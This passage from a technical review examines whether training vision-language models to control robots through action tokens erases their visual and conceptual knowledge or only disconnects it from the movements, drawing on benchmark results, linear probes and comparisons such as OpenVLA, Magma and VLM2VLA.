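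The gap between the two versions is weak evidence about the effect of the tokens. PaLI-X was more than four times as large and had different pretraining, and robot data made up about half of its fine-tuning mixture, compared with two thirds for PaLM-E. On a broader set of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions averaged 62%, against 32% for RT-1. Some of the individual scores also come from very few trials. The celebrity test used three celebrities with five runs each, so the scores of 33% for PaLM-E and 53% for PaLI-X represent five and eight successes out of 15.

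Brohan and colleagues also trained a variant of the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps to write a short plan in words before its action tokens. In one demonstration, when asked what could hammer a nail, the model answers "Rocks" and then produces a movement. The model can thus use words and action tokens together in a single answer, although the paper gives no success rates for this variant.

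To find out where the generalisation came from, the team trained PaLI-X in three ways and measured average success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Training | 5B model | 55B model |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on robot data | 9% | not tested |
| Pretrained VLM, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained VLM, then robot and web data together | 44% | 62% |

(The paper prints 63% for the last figure, but the six scores behind it average 62%.)

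Pretraining made a large difference even when fine-tuning used only robot data, so fine-tuning can't have erased everything useful. The model trained from scratch is a weak baseline, though. RT-1 reached 32% on the same tests with 35 million parameters and no VLM, which suggests that 5 billion parameters were too many to train on robot data alone.

Adding web data raised the larger model's success rate by about ten percentage points and the smaller model's by only two. In the smaller model, success with the easier unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 60%, but success against unfamiliar backgrounds fell. Brohan and colleagues conclude that web data keeps the model from forgetting its earlier concepts. They therefore think that robot training can make a model forget concepts, but that reusing its tokens for actions does not.

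This experiment can't show whether taking over rare tokens does any harm, because PaLI-X's action tokens were ordinary numbers. It also left out the symbol, reasoning and person tasks, where lost knowledge would have been most visible.

### Action training erases knowledge

Dalal, Patel and colleagues state the erasure view most clearly in *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. They describe "representation erosion", in which gradient updates for action prediction progressively overwrite the representations that let a VLM generalise. After they fine-tuned a small VLM on robot actions, it became worse at answering questions about images, describing motion, locating things in space and judging orientation.

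Their model outputs continuous movements and takes over no tokens, and they trained its backbone only through LoRA matrices. If they are right, concepts can erode without token takeover or full fine-tuning.

*AEGIS* (2026) proposes that gradients from training on continuous movements overpower the weaker and more varied directions that hold pretrained knowledge, because these gradients are concentrated in a few directions of change in the weights. Let κ_k be the share of a gradient's energy that falls in its *k* strongest directions. When *k* is small, κ_k is close to 1 for training on continuous movements but far below 1 for language training, because text pushes the weights in many directions.

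Something similar should happen with action tokens. Once the model gives words almost no probability, the gradient on *h*, the vector used to compute the next-token scores, is nearly a combination of differences between the output-matrix rows for the 256 action tokens. Across examples, these gradients then lie almost entirely in a subspace of at most 255 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

Supporters of the erasure view can also point to the scale of the losses. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, on robot data alone cut its score on the POPE benchmark from 88.87% to 0.04%. *TwinBrainVLA* concludes that learning to control actions "aggressively overwrites the semantic features" needed for answering questions. But POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score near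 zero means the model has stopped giving usable answers, which might happen even if it could still recognise every object.

Training may overwrite whatever it doesn't use, in which case concepts that occur in robot data should survive better than others. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) proposes this hypothesis after finding that OpenVLA handled colour about as well as its original VLM but did much worse on subjects such as traffic signs and weather. A selective loss like this would be harder to explain as a failure to answer.

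Some researchers link erasure indirectly to the choice of tokens. *Actions as Language* argues that the least likely tokens are so far from a VLM's normal output that developers often resort to full fine-tuning, which then overwrites the model's knowledge.

Even if the erasure view is right, the loss may be avoidable. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, also write that action training overwrites the weight directions behind visual and language understanding. They took the difference between a VLA's weights and the original VLM's, split it into components, and learned how much of each to keep.

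They applied this to two VLAs built on PaliGemma. The original VLM answered 53.8% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about images. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, answered 8.2% correctly, and merging raised this to 48.7% with almost no loss in success on robot tasks. For π0-FAST, which uses action tokens, merging raised the score from 9.9% to 28.9% but lowered success on robot tasks by about nine points. Aissi and colleagues suggest that π0-FAST recovered less because it uses one output head for both language and actions.

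Merging shows that much of the damage to language was unnecessary for control. It can't show that the knowledge survived in the VLA, because merging puts the VLM's original weights back.

### The knowledge survives but does not reach the action

The disconnection view combines two independent claims. The first is that robot training hides the model's knowledge instead of destroying it, and the second is that arbitrary action tokens make it hard for a policy to use that knowledge.

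The claim about hidden knowledge comes from research on text models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave the name "spurious forgetting" to a drop in performance that occurs when a model still has the knowledge for an old task but no longer applies it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to robots in *ChatVLA*. They found that a VLA trained only on robot data scored zero on all six of their question-answering and understanding benchmarks and only "murmured" when asked something. When the robot data also included short, formulaic explanations of each action, the scores rose well above zero.

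Zhou and colleagues infer that the explanations "reactivated" knowledge the model still had, since stock phrases could hardly have taught it to answer general questions. This is a reasonable argument against reading the zero scores as a total loss of knowledge. But the model trained on the explanations while it learned to act, so they may have protected the knowledge instead of reactivating it. Adding them after robot training would have been a better test.

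Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how facts can become hidden. They trained a language model on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered without any of its facts returning to the training data, and finally declined slowly. The recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

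They explain this with a simplified model in which all questions produce partly similar activations. If α is the degree of similarity and δ̄ the average gradient from the new facts, the activation *h_a* for an old fact changes at the rate

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄.

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so the old facts all move together and keep their positions relative to one another. The shift raises the scores of the new answers until they beat the correct answer to any question about group A. Even at the low point, though, the correct answer to most of these questions still scored highest among the answers in its own half of the vocabulary. Lasting loss comes from smaller changes specific to each fact, which build up more slowly. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, the shared shifts largely cancelled out, leaving only this gradual forgetting.

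Action tokens look like an extreme case of concentrated answers, since robot prompts have similar wording and every correct answer is drawn from a few hundred vocabulary entries. If the mechanism carries over, a VLA might answer any question with action tokens while keeping most of its knowledge. The concentrated gradient to which *AEGIS* attributes forgetting would then hide knowledge at first rather than erase it, though a training run as long as OpenVLA's could still erode that knowledge.

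Palit and colleagues' results also give a reason not to expect a VLA to recover by itself. In a pretrained language model, recall returned only when the new names gave no clue to their answers, but a robot's camera image gives many clues to the right movement.

The claim about arbitrary tokens is specific to robots. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) argue that such tokens "carry little semantic structure". A VLM has already connected the words "move forward 5 cm" with directions and distances, but when a rare Korean syllable stands for a motion bin, the model has to learn every link between that syllable and a concept from robot data. Zha and colleagues also think that mapping actions to unused tokens can damage the VLM's representations, which is part of the erasure view.

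*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) offers some support for this view. It has a VLM describe movements in its existing vocabulary, using centimetres and degrees, and reports that the model can perform some manipulation before any training on robot data. A model with overwritten tokens could not do this, because it would first have to learn which movements the tokens stand for. The result shows that familiar words give training a head start, but not that a model using arbitrary tokens is still cut off from its inherited concepts once fully trained.

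Holders of the view disagree about writing actions as numbers. In *CLAP*, Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues (2026) object to bare integer strings such as "4 12 98 3 0 0" because they think these have little of the structure of ordinary language. That objection would also apply to the PaLI-X version of RT-2, even though that version took over no rare tokens. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), by contrast, represents each movement as a decimal number so that the policy can draw on spatial knowledge from language.

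Another version of the argument puts the break in the tokenizer, before the VLM is involved. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, point out that developers usually set the action vocabulary without using language. They measured how well a classifier could identify the verb in an instruction from the recorded movement. The raw movements carried 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Plain bins, FAST tokens and tokens from a learned codebook all carried less, and the loss generally grew with compression. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) adds that training on arbitrary codes pulls the VLM's activations towards the geometry of the codes and away from the meaning of the scene.

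A defender of the label view can reply that words are arbitrary too. The id number of "cup" has nothing to do with cups, and the model learned the connection from use. It could learn what an action token means in the same way, and RT-2's results with PaLM-E suggest that it does, at least in part. The disconnection view is therefore more plausible as a claim that the connection is limited. Robot data are much scarcer than text, so a policy may learn to connect its action tokens only with the concepts those data contain.

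### Where the views part

The label view and the erasure view can both be true, because the first is about tokens and the second is about training data. Brohan and colleagues accept parts of both. The two views conflict only if the label view includes the claim that the model's knowledge stays intact. The disconnection view contradicts the label view on whether the choice of tokens matters, and the erasure view on whether the knowledge is still in the network.

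Question answering can't settle the second disagreement, because a model may fail to answer for either reason. A better test is to train the model on a little text after robot training, then ask it about subjects the text didn't cover. Correct answers would have to come from knowledge that survived robot training. Linear probes don't require the model to answer at all, and *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) uses them to look for knowledge layer by layer. But a probe can also find information that the policy never uses.

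Robot tasks have a similar ambiguity, since a robot may fail because it doesn't recognise the target or because it drops the object. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, separate the two by asking an arm to place a cube on one of three printed emojis. The arm executes the task if the cube lands on any card, and recognises the target if it lands on the right one, so

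overall success = execution × recognition.

The original VLM could identify about 90% of the emojis, and fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appear in the robot data's instructions. A policy with an action expert executed the movement well but often chose the wrong card. The erasure and disconnection views both predict this result, so Zhang and colleagues' test can't distinguish between them without also probing the same model or asking it a question.

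A direct test of whether the choice of action tokens matters must change the tokens while keeping the data and training method fixed. The method has to stay fixed because, if *Actions as Language* is right, unfamiliar tokens also lead developers to train more of the network.

| Test | Label view | Erasure view | Disconnection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering after robot training | Little loss if training includes text; the choice of tokens adds none | Large and lasting loss, worst on subjects missing from the robot data | Scores may collapse, but a little text training restores them |
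| Linear probes | About as accurate as on the original VLM | Clearly less accurate than on the original VLM | Still accurate in some layers, even when the answer or movement is wrong |
| Unfamiliar robot tasks | Success if the concept is new but the movement is familiar | Failure on concepts that probes no longer find | Failure even on concepts that probes still find |
| Different action tokens, all else fixed | No difference | Little difference, because the robot data do the damage | Better use of knowledge with tokens whose meaning fits the movement |

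## Is the knowledge erased or out of reach?

VLAs show their largest recorded losses when asked ordinary questions about pictures. *Actions as Language* tested several VLAs on twelve standard question-answering benchmarks, along with Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA was built on. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve. ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it produces action tokens, did little better. π0.5 scored 10% or less on eight of the twelve, even though its training included image-and-text data. The table shows eight of the benchmarks.

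| Benchmark score (%) | Prismatic | OpenVLA | ECoT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 35.0 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 24.0 |
| General questions in English (MMBench) | 66.2 | 0 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| General questions in Chinese (MMBench) | 55.7 | 43.0 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 54.6 | 0 | 0 | 27.0 |
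| Charts (ChartQA) | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 30.8 | 0 | 25.6 | 2.7 |

Prismatic is not a suitable baseline for π0.5, because π0.5 is built on PaliGemma. π0.5 also normally receives images from several cameras, while a benchmark question comes with one image, so the testers had to blank out the other inputs. That may have lowered its score. But Aissi and colleagues also found a steep drop from PaliGemma to π0.5 on VQAv2.

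### Why a zero is hard to read

OpenVLA was trained to output only action tokens. Asked which bar in a chart is tallest, it may well reply with a string of action tokens, which a scoring script would mark wrong even if the network internally represents the correct answer.

OpenVLA's scores seem to depend heavily on the form of the answer. It scored 0 on the English MMBench but 43.0 on the Chinese translation, which uses the same pictures. That is not far below Prismatic's 55.7. A model that had lost its knowledge of what is in the pictures would fail in both languages. Either OpenVLA still gives usable answers to the Chinese prompts, or the scoring gives credit for unusable ones. In both cases, the English zero is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The only other benchmark on which OpenVLA scored above zero is MMMU, where its 26.3% is about what guessing would earn, since most questions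 have four options.

The first MolmoAct shows the same unevenness. It scored 58.7 on scanned documents but 2.0 on science diagrams, where random guessing among four options would be right about a quarter of the time.

ECoT is a harder case because it still writes words. But it was trained to write one kind of text, a plan for a robot arm, and a plan is the wrong answer to a question about a chart. So its low scores don't rule out hidden knowledge either.

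### Answering with a cube

A fairer test would let the robot answer by moving. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (June 2026) introduced one, called Act2Answer. A simulated arm has a cube and two pictures in front of it, and the instruction describes the picture it should put the cube on, for example as "the more smiling person" or "the picture of sheep". The movement is short and nearly the same every time, so success should depend mainly on choosing the correct picture.

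The test adapts 1,720 questions in twelve categories from five existing VLM benchmarks. A language model rewrote each question as a short command, and people checked the results. The team also removed pictures whose important details were too small for VLAs, many of which work with low-resolution images. Because some policies strongly prefer one side, every question runs twice with the pictures swapped, for a total of 3,440 episodes. InternVLA-M1, for instance, chose the correct traffic sign in 87% of episodes in one layout and 20% in the other, an average of about 53%, which is close to chance.

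An episode counts as a success if the cube ends up within a set distance of the centre of the correct picture. For a category with *N* episodes, the team treats a score as different from chance if it lies more than

Δ = 1.96 × √(0.25/N)

away from 50%. This is 5.7 percentage points for most categories, which have 300 episodes, and 8.3 points for celebrities, which have 140. Two runs of the same question are not fully independent, so a margin of about 8 points is safer for the larger categories too.

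Because VLMs can't move a cube, the team showed them the first camera frame and asked whether they saw the named item and where it was. An answer counted only if the location was also correct.

Two of the tested VLAs are especially useful for judging token takeover. π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, has an action expert and uses no action tokens. *Magma* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name, which Microsoft Research and several universities built to operate software, control robots and answer questions about images.

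| Act2Answer score (%) | Prismatic (in words) | OpenVLA | π0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 86 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 49 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 46 | 37 |
| Attribute (which has more of a property) | 59 | 51 | 50 | 63 |
| State (such as drier grass) | 61 | 49 | 48 | 59 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 51 | 72 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| Time on a clock | 96 | 49 | 48 | 77 |
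| Public information signs | 75 | 49 | 46 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 48 | 80 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 38 | 94 |
| Animals and plants | 82 | 52 | 45 | 77 |

OpenVLA did well on colour, beat chance on shape, and was near chance on everything else. It scored 50% on celebrities, where Prismatic had been almost perfect. Magma was well above chance in most categories and did better on both kinds of sign than Prismatic did when answering in words.

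Clumsiness is unlikely to explain OpenVLA's results. Its colour score of 89% means that the arm can put a cube on a chosen picture at least that often. If the arm puts the cube on either picture as often in the traffic-sign episodes as in the colour ones, its 46% score on traffic signs means that it picked the correct sign in at most 46/89, or 52%, of the episodes in which it hit a picture. The two rates may not match exactly, because OpenVLA is sensitive to how the scene looks. When the team made the pictures 40% larger, its colour score fell from 89% to 71%.

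The comparison with Prismatic exaggerates the loss in some categories and can't detect one in others. Prismatic answered questions, whereas the robots received commands, and wording alone can make a large difference. Qwen3-8B, another VLM, fell from 86% to 55% on emotion and from 93% to 80% on traffic signs when it was given robot-style commands instead of questions. Its celebrity score stayed at 100%, so wording probably doesn't explain OpenVLA's failure there. In counting, Prismatic itself scored close to chance, so OpenVLA had little measurable ability to lose.

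PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, scored between 47% and 53% in every category. It scored 47% on colour, where π0 reached 86%. PaliGemma can probably tell red from blue but can't answer a question in this form without further training. Its scores are ambiguous in the same way as OpenVLA's zeros, even though PaliGemma is a VLM with no robot training, so they can't show how much knowledge π0 lost.

Act2Answer shows that OpenVLA does not act on knowledge its backbone had. This would happen whether the knowledge was erased or only disconnected, so the paper also examines the networks' internals.

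### Probes on the way to the arm

For four of the categories (attribute, state, emotion and counting), the team trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict which side held the correct picture. The probes did best in the middle layers of the backbone and worse towards the layers that produce the movement.

To compare models, the team took the best probe from the backbone and the best from the part of the network that produces actions, and calculated

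retention = (best action-part accuracy − 50%) / (best backbone accuracy − 50%).

A value of 1 means the answer is as easy to read in the action part as in the backbone, and 0 means the probes detect nothing in the action part.

| | Best backbone probe | Best action-part probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.87 |
| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 0.77 |
| π0 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 0.36 |

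These are averages over the categories, so the last column differs slightly from what the first two would give. The other three models the team probed fall between Magma and π0.

OpenVLA's arm scored between 48% and 51% in these four categories, but a probe on its action part identified the correct side 64.6% of the time. Some information about the answer apparently reaches the part of the network that produces the movement but doesn't affect where the cube goes. This is the best evidence so far for the disconnection view's first claim, that robot training hides knowledge instead of destroying it.

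π0 seems to lose the information in a different place, between its backbone and its action expert. Its backbone probes did almost as well as OpenVLA's, but little of the signal appears in the expert, a separate network that has to learn from robot data which of the backbone's activations matter. OpenVLA and Magma have no separate expert. The labels in the team's plots suggest that, for these two models, "action part" means the activations at the action tokens, which pass through the same layers as the words. The difference in retention between π0 (0.36) and OpenVLA (0.77) may therefore reflect how the two networks are built more than how much knowledge each has lost.

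### What a linear probe can show

Retention compares two parts of the same VLA and leaves out the VLM it came from. Suppose a probe on a VLM is right 90% of the time, and robot training lowers its accuracy to 60% in both the backbone and the action part. Retention would be a perfect 1, although most of the readable information would be gone. To measure erasure, the team would have had to run the same probes on Prismatic.

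The choice of categories also limits the result. Prismatic scored only 52% to 61% on three of the four, so there was little knowledge of those three to look for. The worst failures were on celebrities, clock times and signs, and nobody has yet reported layer-by-layer probes of this kind for them. It is therefore still unknown whether OpenVLA internally represents who Taylor Swift is or what a yield sign means.

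A probe can succeed even if the VLA has lost the link between a word and what it looks like, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. Suppose a VLA is told to put the cube on the person who is smiling more. Its activations may record the shape of each mouth, which the vision encoder can supply without any help from language. From a few hundred labelled examples, the probe can learn that an upturned mouth marks the correct side, even if the VLA no longer connects that shape with the word "smiling".

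Reporting only the best layer also inflates the scores. If a probe's test set had 60 episodes, a probe that detected nothing would score 50%, give or take 6.5 points, and the best of 30 independent probes like that would average about 63%. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real effect must be smaller. The best probe of π0's action part reached only 55.4%, so luck probably adds roughly five points at most. OpenVLA's 64.6% would then still be well above chance.

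If a probe fails to find a fact, that is weak evidence that the fact was erased. A linear probe draws one flat boundary through the space of activations, and the network may store the fact in a way that no flat boundary can detect. The fact may also be in a layer or at a token that the researchers didn't probe.

To learn whether the policy uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the movement changes with it.

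### Magma also takes over tokens

The results count against token takeover being what destroys a model's concepts. π0 takes over no tokens, yet of the three VLAs in the table it had the lowest retention and the lowest average score, at about 50%. Magma did well even though it does take over tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, it writes robot movements with the last 256 entries of its language model's vocabulary, which they describe as barely used and chose by following OpenVLA.

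Magma can also still answer questions in words. It scored 80.0 on VQAv2 and 66.5 on TextVQA, while LLaVA-1.5, a VLM of similar size with no robot training, scored 78.5 and 58.2. One set of weights can therefore predict action tokens, recognise celebrities and read text in photographs.

Magma is enough to refute the claim that takeover must ruin a model's concepts. It can't show that takeover does no harm, because nobody has trained a second Magma that differs only in its action tokens. *Actions as Language* made a similar comparison with another model, and the variant with action tokens kept most of its ability to answer questions.

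Magma differs from OpenVLA in nearly everything except the tokens. Its language model is the newer Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. Of its about 39 million training samples, 9.4 million show robots. Most of the others are video clips, but they also include 2.7 million screenshots and 1.2 million image-text pairs. Magma was trained for at most three passes through this mixture, while OpenVLA was trained for 27 passes through robot data alone.

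Yang and colleagues also added two exercises that tie words to places in an image. In one, they draw numbered marks on the objects in a picture, and the model says which mark to act on. In the other, the model predicts how the marks will move through a video. On one set of simulated robot tasks, adding these exercises to the rest of the training mixture doubled the success rate, from 17.7% to 35.4% of trials. Act2Answer also requires a model to connect a phrase with a place on a table, so Magma may score well there partly because of these exercises and not just because of the image-and-text data.

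*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* concludes more generally that models co-trained on robot data and image-and-text data do better than those trained almost entirely on robot data. That is true of the group averages, but not of every model. Among the co-trained models, Magma averages 72% over the twelve categories, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 averages 62%, and InternVLA-M1 averages only 56%, the same as SpatialVLA, which learned almost entirely from robot data. Co-training evidently helps some models much more than others, and π0.5's poor benchmark scores fit that pattern.

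### OpenVLA compared directly with Prismatic

*Don't Blind Your VLA*, which shares several authors with the Act2Answer study, used an earlier test called VL-Think. A simulated arm has to put a carrot on the board that shows a named colour, shape or symbol. The carrot always starts where the arm can grasp it reliably. Prismatic again answers in words, saying whether it sees the matching board and whether that board is on the left, in the centre or on the right.

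| VL-Think success (%) | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with visual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 | 29 |
| Direction of an arrow | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 | 27 |
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 | 30 |

The last column shows results for a remedy described below. OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colour but scored 38 points lower on public information signs and 30 points lower on weather icons. If each scene has three boards, as the answer options suggest, guessing would succeed about a third of the time. OpenVLA scored at or below that level on all the signs and symbols.

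The paper overstates the decline when it describes it as marked in every subject except colour. The gap for odd and even numbers is two points, within the spread between runs, and Prismatic had little knowledge of laundry symbols to begin with. The agreement with Act2Answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Act2Answer's colour, traffic-sign and public-information questions come from VL-Think.

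The pattern still fits the team's hypothesis that concepts survive better if they occur in robot data. But the same pattern would appear if OpenVLA still recognised the weather icons and had never learned to move towards one.

### Overlapping clusters and scattered attention

To find out whether the knowledge was still there, the team showed Prismatic and OpenVLA photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked "Do you see" followed by the object's name, and recorded the activations at that name. They then plotted the activations with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and is designed to keep similar ones close together. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters in Prismatic's middle layers, but the clusters overlapped for OpenVLA. The team calls this representation collapse, meaning that activations that used to be distinct have moved into a narrower region.

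A t-SNE plot like this can suggest a loss but can't measure it, because t-SNE distorts large distances. The longer version of *Don't Blind Your VLA* describes its plots as "illustrative only". The question also names the object, so the input differs between cups and knives, and a network could form separate clusters without using the photograph. The overlap in OpenVLA suggests that the differences between the three names have become small compared with other variation in the activations, but the model may still be able to tell a cup from a knife.

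The team also examined attention, the mechanism by which each position in a layer draws information from other positions. They plotted the attention weights over an image to see which parts contributed most. When the question was whether there was a plate in the scene, the weights in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a newer VLM, concentrated on the plate. In OpenVLA they spread into the background or fell on other objects. But OpenVLA's backbone is Prismatic, not Qwen2.5-VL. Prismatic's attention may have been just as scattered before any robot training, and the published maps don't include it.

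Linear probes gave the most reliable numbers. The team trained them to sort photographs into 100 ImageNet categories, using the average activation over all image patches.

| Network | Accuracy on 100 categories |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA as released | 79.9% |
| OpenVLA after further training on one set of robot tasks | 77.5% |
| OpenVLA after the same training with visual alignment | 82.1% |
| C-RADIOv3, a vision model used as teacher | 87.3% |

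The paper calls the fall from 79.9% to 77.5% sharp, but 2.4 percentage points is a modest loss. The accuracy itself is more informative than the drop. Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so even after its long training on action tokens, OpenVLA still carries enough information to identify most of the photographs. This is evidence against wholesale erasure of visual knowledge, and it doesn't fit well with the word "collapse". The comparison starts with the released OpenVLA, so it doesn't show how much OpenVLA lost relative to Prismatic. The test also involves no words, and a network may keep the visual features of a road sign while losing their connection to its name.

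### Restoring the visual features

The remedy in *Don't Blind Your VLA* adds a second goal to fine-tuning. While the VLA learns to predict actions, its activations for each image patch must also stay similar to those of a frozen teacher, C-RADIOv3. If *h_j* is the VLA's activation for patch *j* in a middle layer, *z_j* the teacher's, and *P* a small network that converts one format to the other, the loss for *k* patches is

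L = L_action − λ · (1/k) Σ_j cos(P(h_j), z_j),

where cos is the cosine similarity and λ = 0.2 in the best version. The team keeps *P* frozen as well. If *P* could learn, it would adapt to whatever activations the VLA happened to produce, and the loss would fall without any improvement in the VLA.

With 1,400 demonstrations and LoRA, alignment raised average success on tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions from 53% to 61%, and under visual disturbances from 66% to 72%. On the LIBERO benchmark, OpenVLA's average rose from 85% to 94%. Freezing the vision encoder to protect it reduced success to between 1% and 5% on every task. Aligning the middle layers worked best. On the tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, aligning early layers gave 51% success and aligning late layers gave 54%. The team infers that the damage occurs mainly where the network combines images with language,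 though the layers where alignment helps most need not be the ones that were damaged.

Alignment helped much less with the knowledge that OpenVLA had lost. On VL-Think, scores rose from 69% to 82% for colour, from 40% to 48% for shape, and by six points for public information signs. They hardly changed for arrows, traffic signs and laundry symbols, and fell slightly for weather icons. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* reports a similar result for π0, where a related method raised the shape score from 49% to 56% but left emotion and attribute scores at chance.

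If OpenVLA had retained the signs' meanings and only lacked clear visual features, better features should have made some of that knowledge usable again. They mostly did not, which is mild evidence that robot training damaged the link between the symbols and their names. The team blames the narrow fine-tuning data and LoRA's limited capacity. Their demonstrations covered 16 objects on 16 tables, and the model can't learn what a sign is called from a teacher that supplies only visual features. A better test would be to train the aligned model to act on a few traffic signs and then try it on others. If it succeeded with signs it had never practised, that would mean their names were still in the network.

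## Does the choice of tokens matter, or only the training?

OpenVLA and Magma reuse the same kind of tokens for robot actions, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether the choice of tokens itself does harm. *Actions as Language* comes closest to a test that changes only the tokens.

### Two copies of Gemma 3

The paper's method, VLM2VLA, starts from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people steer a small robot arm to move household objects. Gemini 2.5, a Google VLM, splits each recording into steps. It gives every step a short name, such as "Grasp Lid Handle", and describes the movement's direction in words. Labelling the whole dataset cost about $900.

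The trained model controls the robot by answering three prompts in turn:

1. Given the camera image and the user's instruction, it lists the subtasks.
2. Given the current image and one subtask, it describes the movement, for example as mostly downward and slightly to the right.
3. Given the image, the subtask and that description, it writes a list of movements.

Each movement consists of four numbers, for forward, left, up and the gripper. The output [-0.002, -0.004, -0.023, 1.0] moves the hand 2 mm back, 4 mm to the right and 23 mm down with the gripper open. The method leaves out rotation. Gemini compares images from before and after each list of movements to determine whether the robot should retry the subtask or go on to the next.

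Despite the paper's title, the movement itself is a string of bare numbers rather than a sentence. Ishitoya and colleagues object to strings of this kind.

The comparison model, VLM2VLA-AT, replaces the ten digits with ten of Gemma 3's reserved unused tokens. If R0 stands for the token that replaces 0, and so on, then −0.023 becomes −R0.R0R2R3. The minus signs, decimal points, brackets and all the words in the subtasks and descriptions stay the same. Both models start from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and train LoRA matrices of rank 16 on the same data.

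### What the two models still knew

| Benchmark score (%) | Gemma 3 before robot training | Reserved tokens | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 46.0 | 45.9 | 42.7 |
| Questions that need the image (MMStar) | 46.3 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| Reading text (OCRBench) | 75.0 | 65.5 | 63.9 |
| General questions in English (MMBench) | 76.9 | 70.9 | 68.5 |
| General questions in Chinese (MMBench) | 74.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
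| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 68.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 80.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 50.4 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 78.5 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 55.1 | 41.8 | 58.3 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 50.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 |
| Average of these eleven | 63.9 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

Both models kept more than 90% of the original average, whereas OpenVLA scored zero on most of the same benchmarks. The reserved-token model did not forget much more than the digit model. Without ChartQA, their averages differ by only 0.1 points. The digit model had a clearer lead on a twelfth benchmark, MME, which uses a points scale. It scored 1,391.7, compared with 1,082.2 for the reserved-token model and 1,182.3 for the original Gemma.

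ChartQA is the only percentage benchmark with a large gap. The answer to a question about a chart is often a number. The reserved-token model had learned to write R2 instead of 2 in lists of movements, and it may have done the same when answering questions about charts. The digit model was trained to write numbers and ended up slightly better than the original. If this explanation is right, the 13-point loss on ChartQA comes from how the model writes its answers rather than from a poorer understanding of charts. Searching its wrong answers for reserved tokens would be an easy way to check.

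*Actions as Language* acknowledges that LoRA seems to be the main reason both models retain so much of their earlier knowledge. This counts against the paper's claim that LoRA protects a VLM only if the robot data resemble what the VLM has already learned. LoRA also protected the model trained with reserved tokens, which are about as unfamiliar as tokens can be.

Besides using LoRA, both models learned to write subtasks and descriptions in English, which may also have helped protect them, in the same way as ChatVLA's short explanations. Since both models had the same English text and the same LoRA setup, comparing them can't show whether the text or LoRA helped more.

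### The item above Ash Ketchum

The robot tests took place in a toy kitchen, with 30 trials per task for each model. Two of the five tasks, picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate, appear in the training data. A third combined two familiar tasks. In the fourth, the instruction to pick up the carrot came in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, with 30 trials in each language. The last was to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from *Pokémon* who doesn't appear in the robot data.

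The two models scored about the same on the simple tasks, but their scores differed more on the harder ones. On the Ash Ketchum task, the reserved-token model scored 30% and the digit model 60%. *Actions as Language* suggests that the reserved tokens leave a gap between the VLM's knowledge and the movements it writes. This would support the disconnection view, because the same two models had scored about the same on most of the question-answering benchmarks.

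With 30 trials each, the scores correspond to 9 and 18 successes. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.12,

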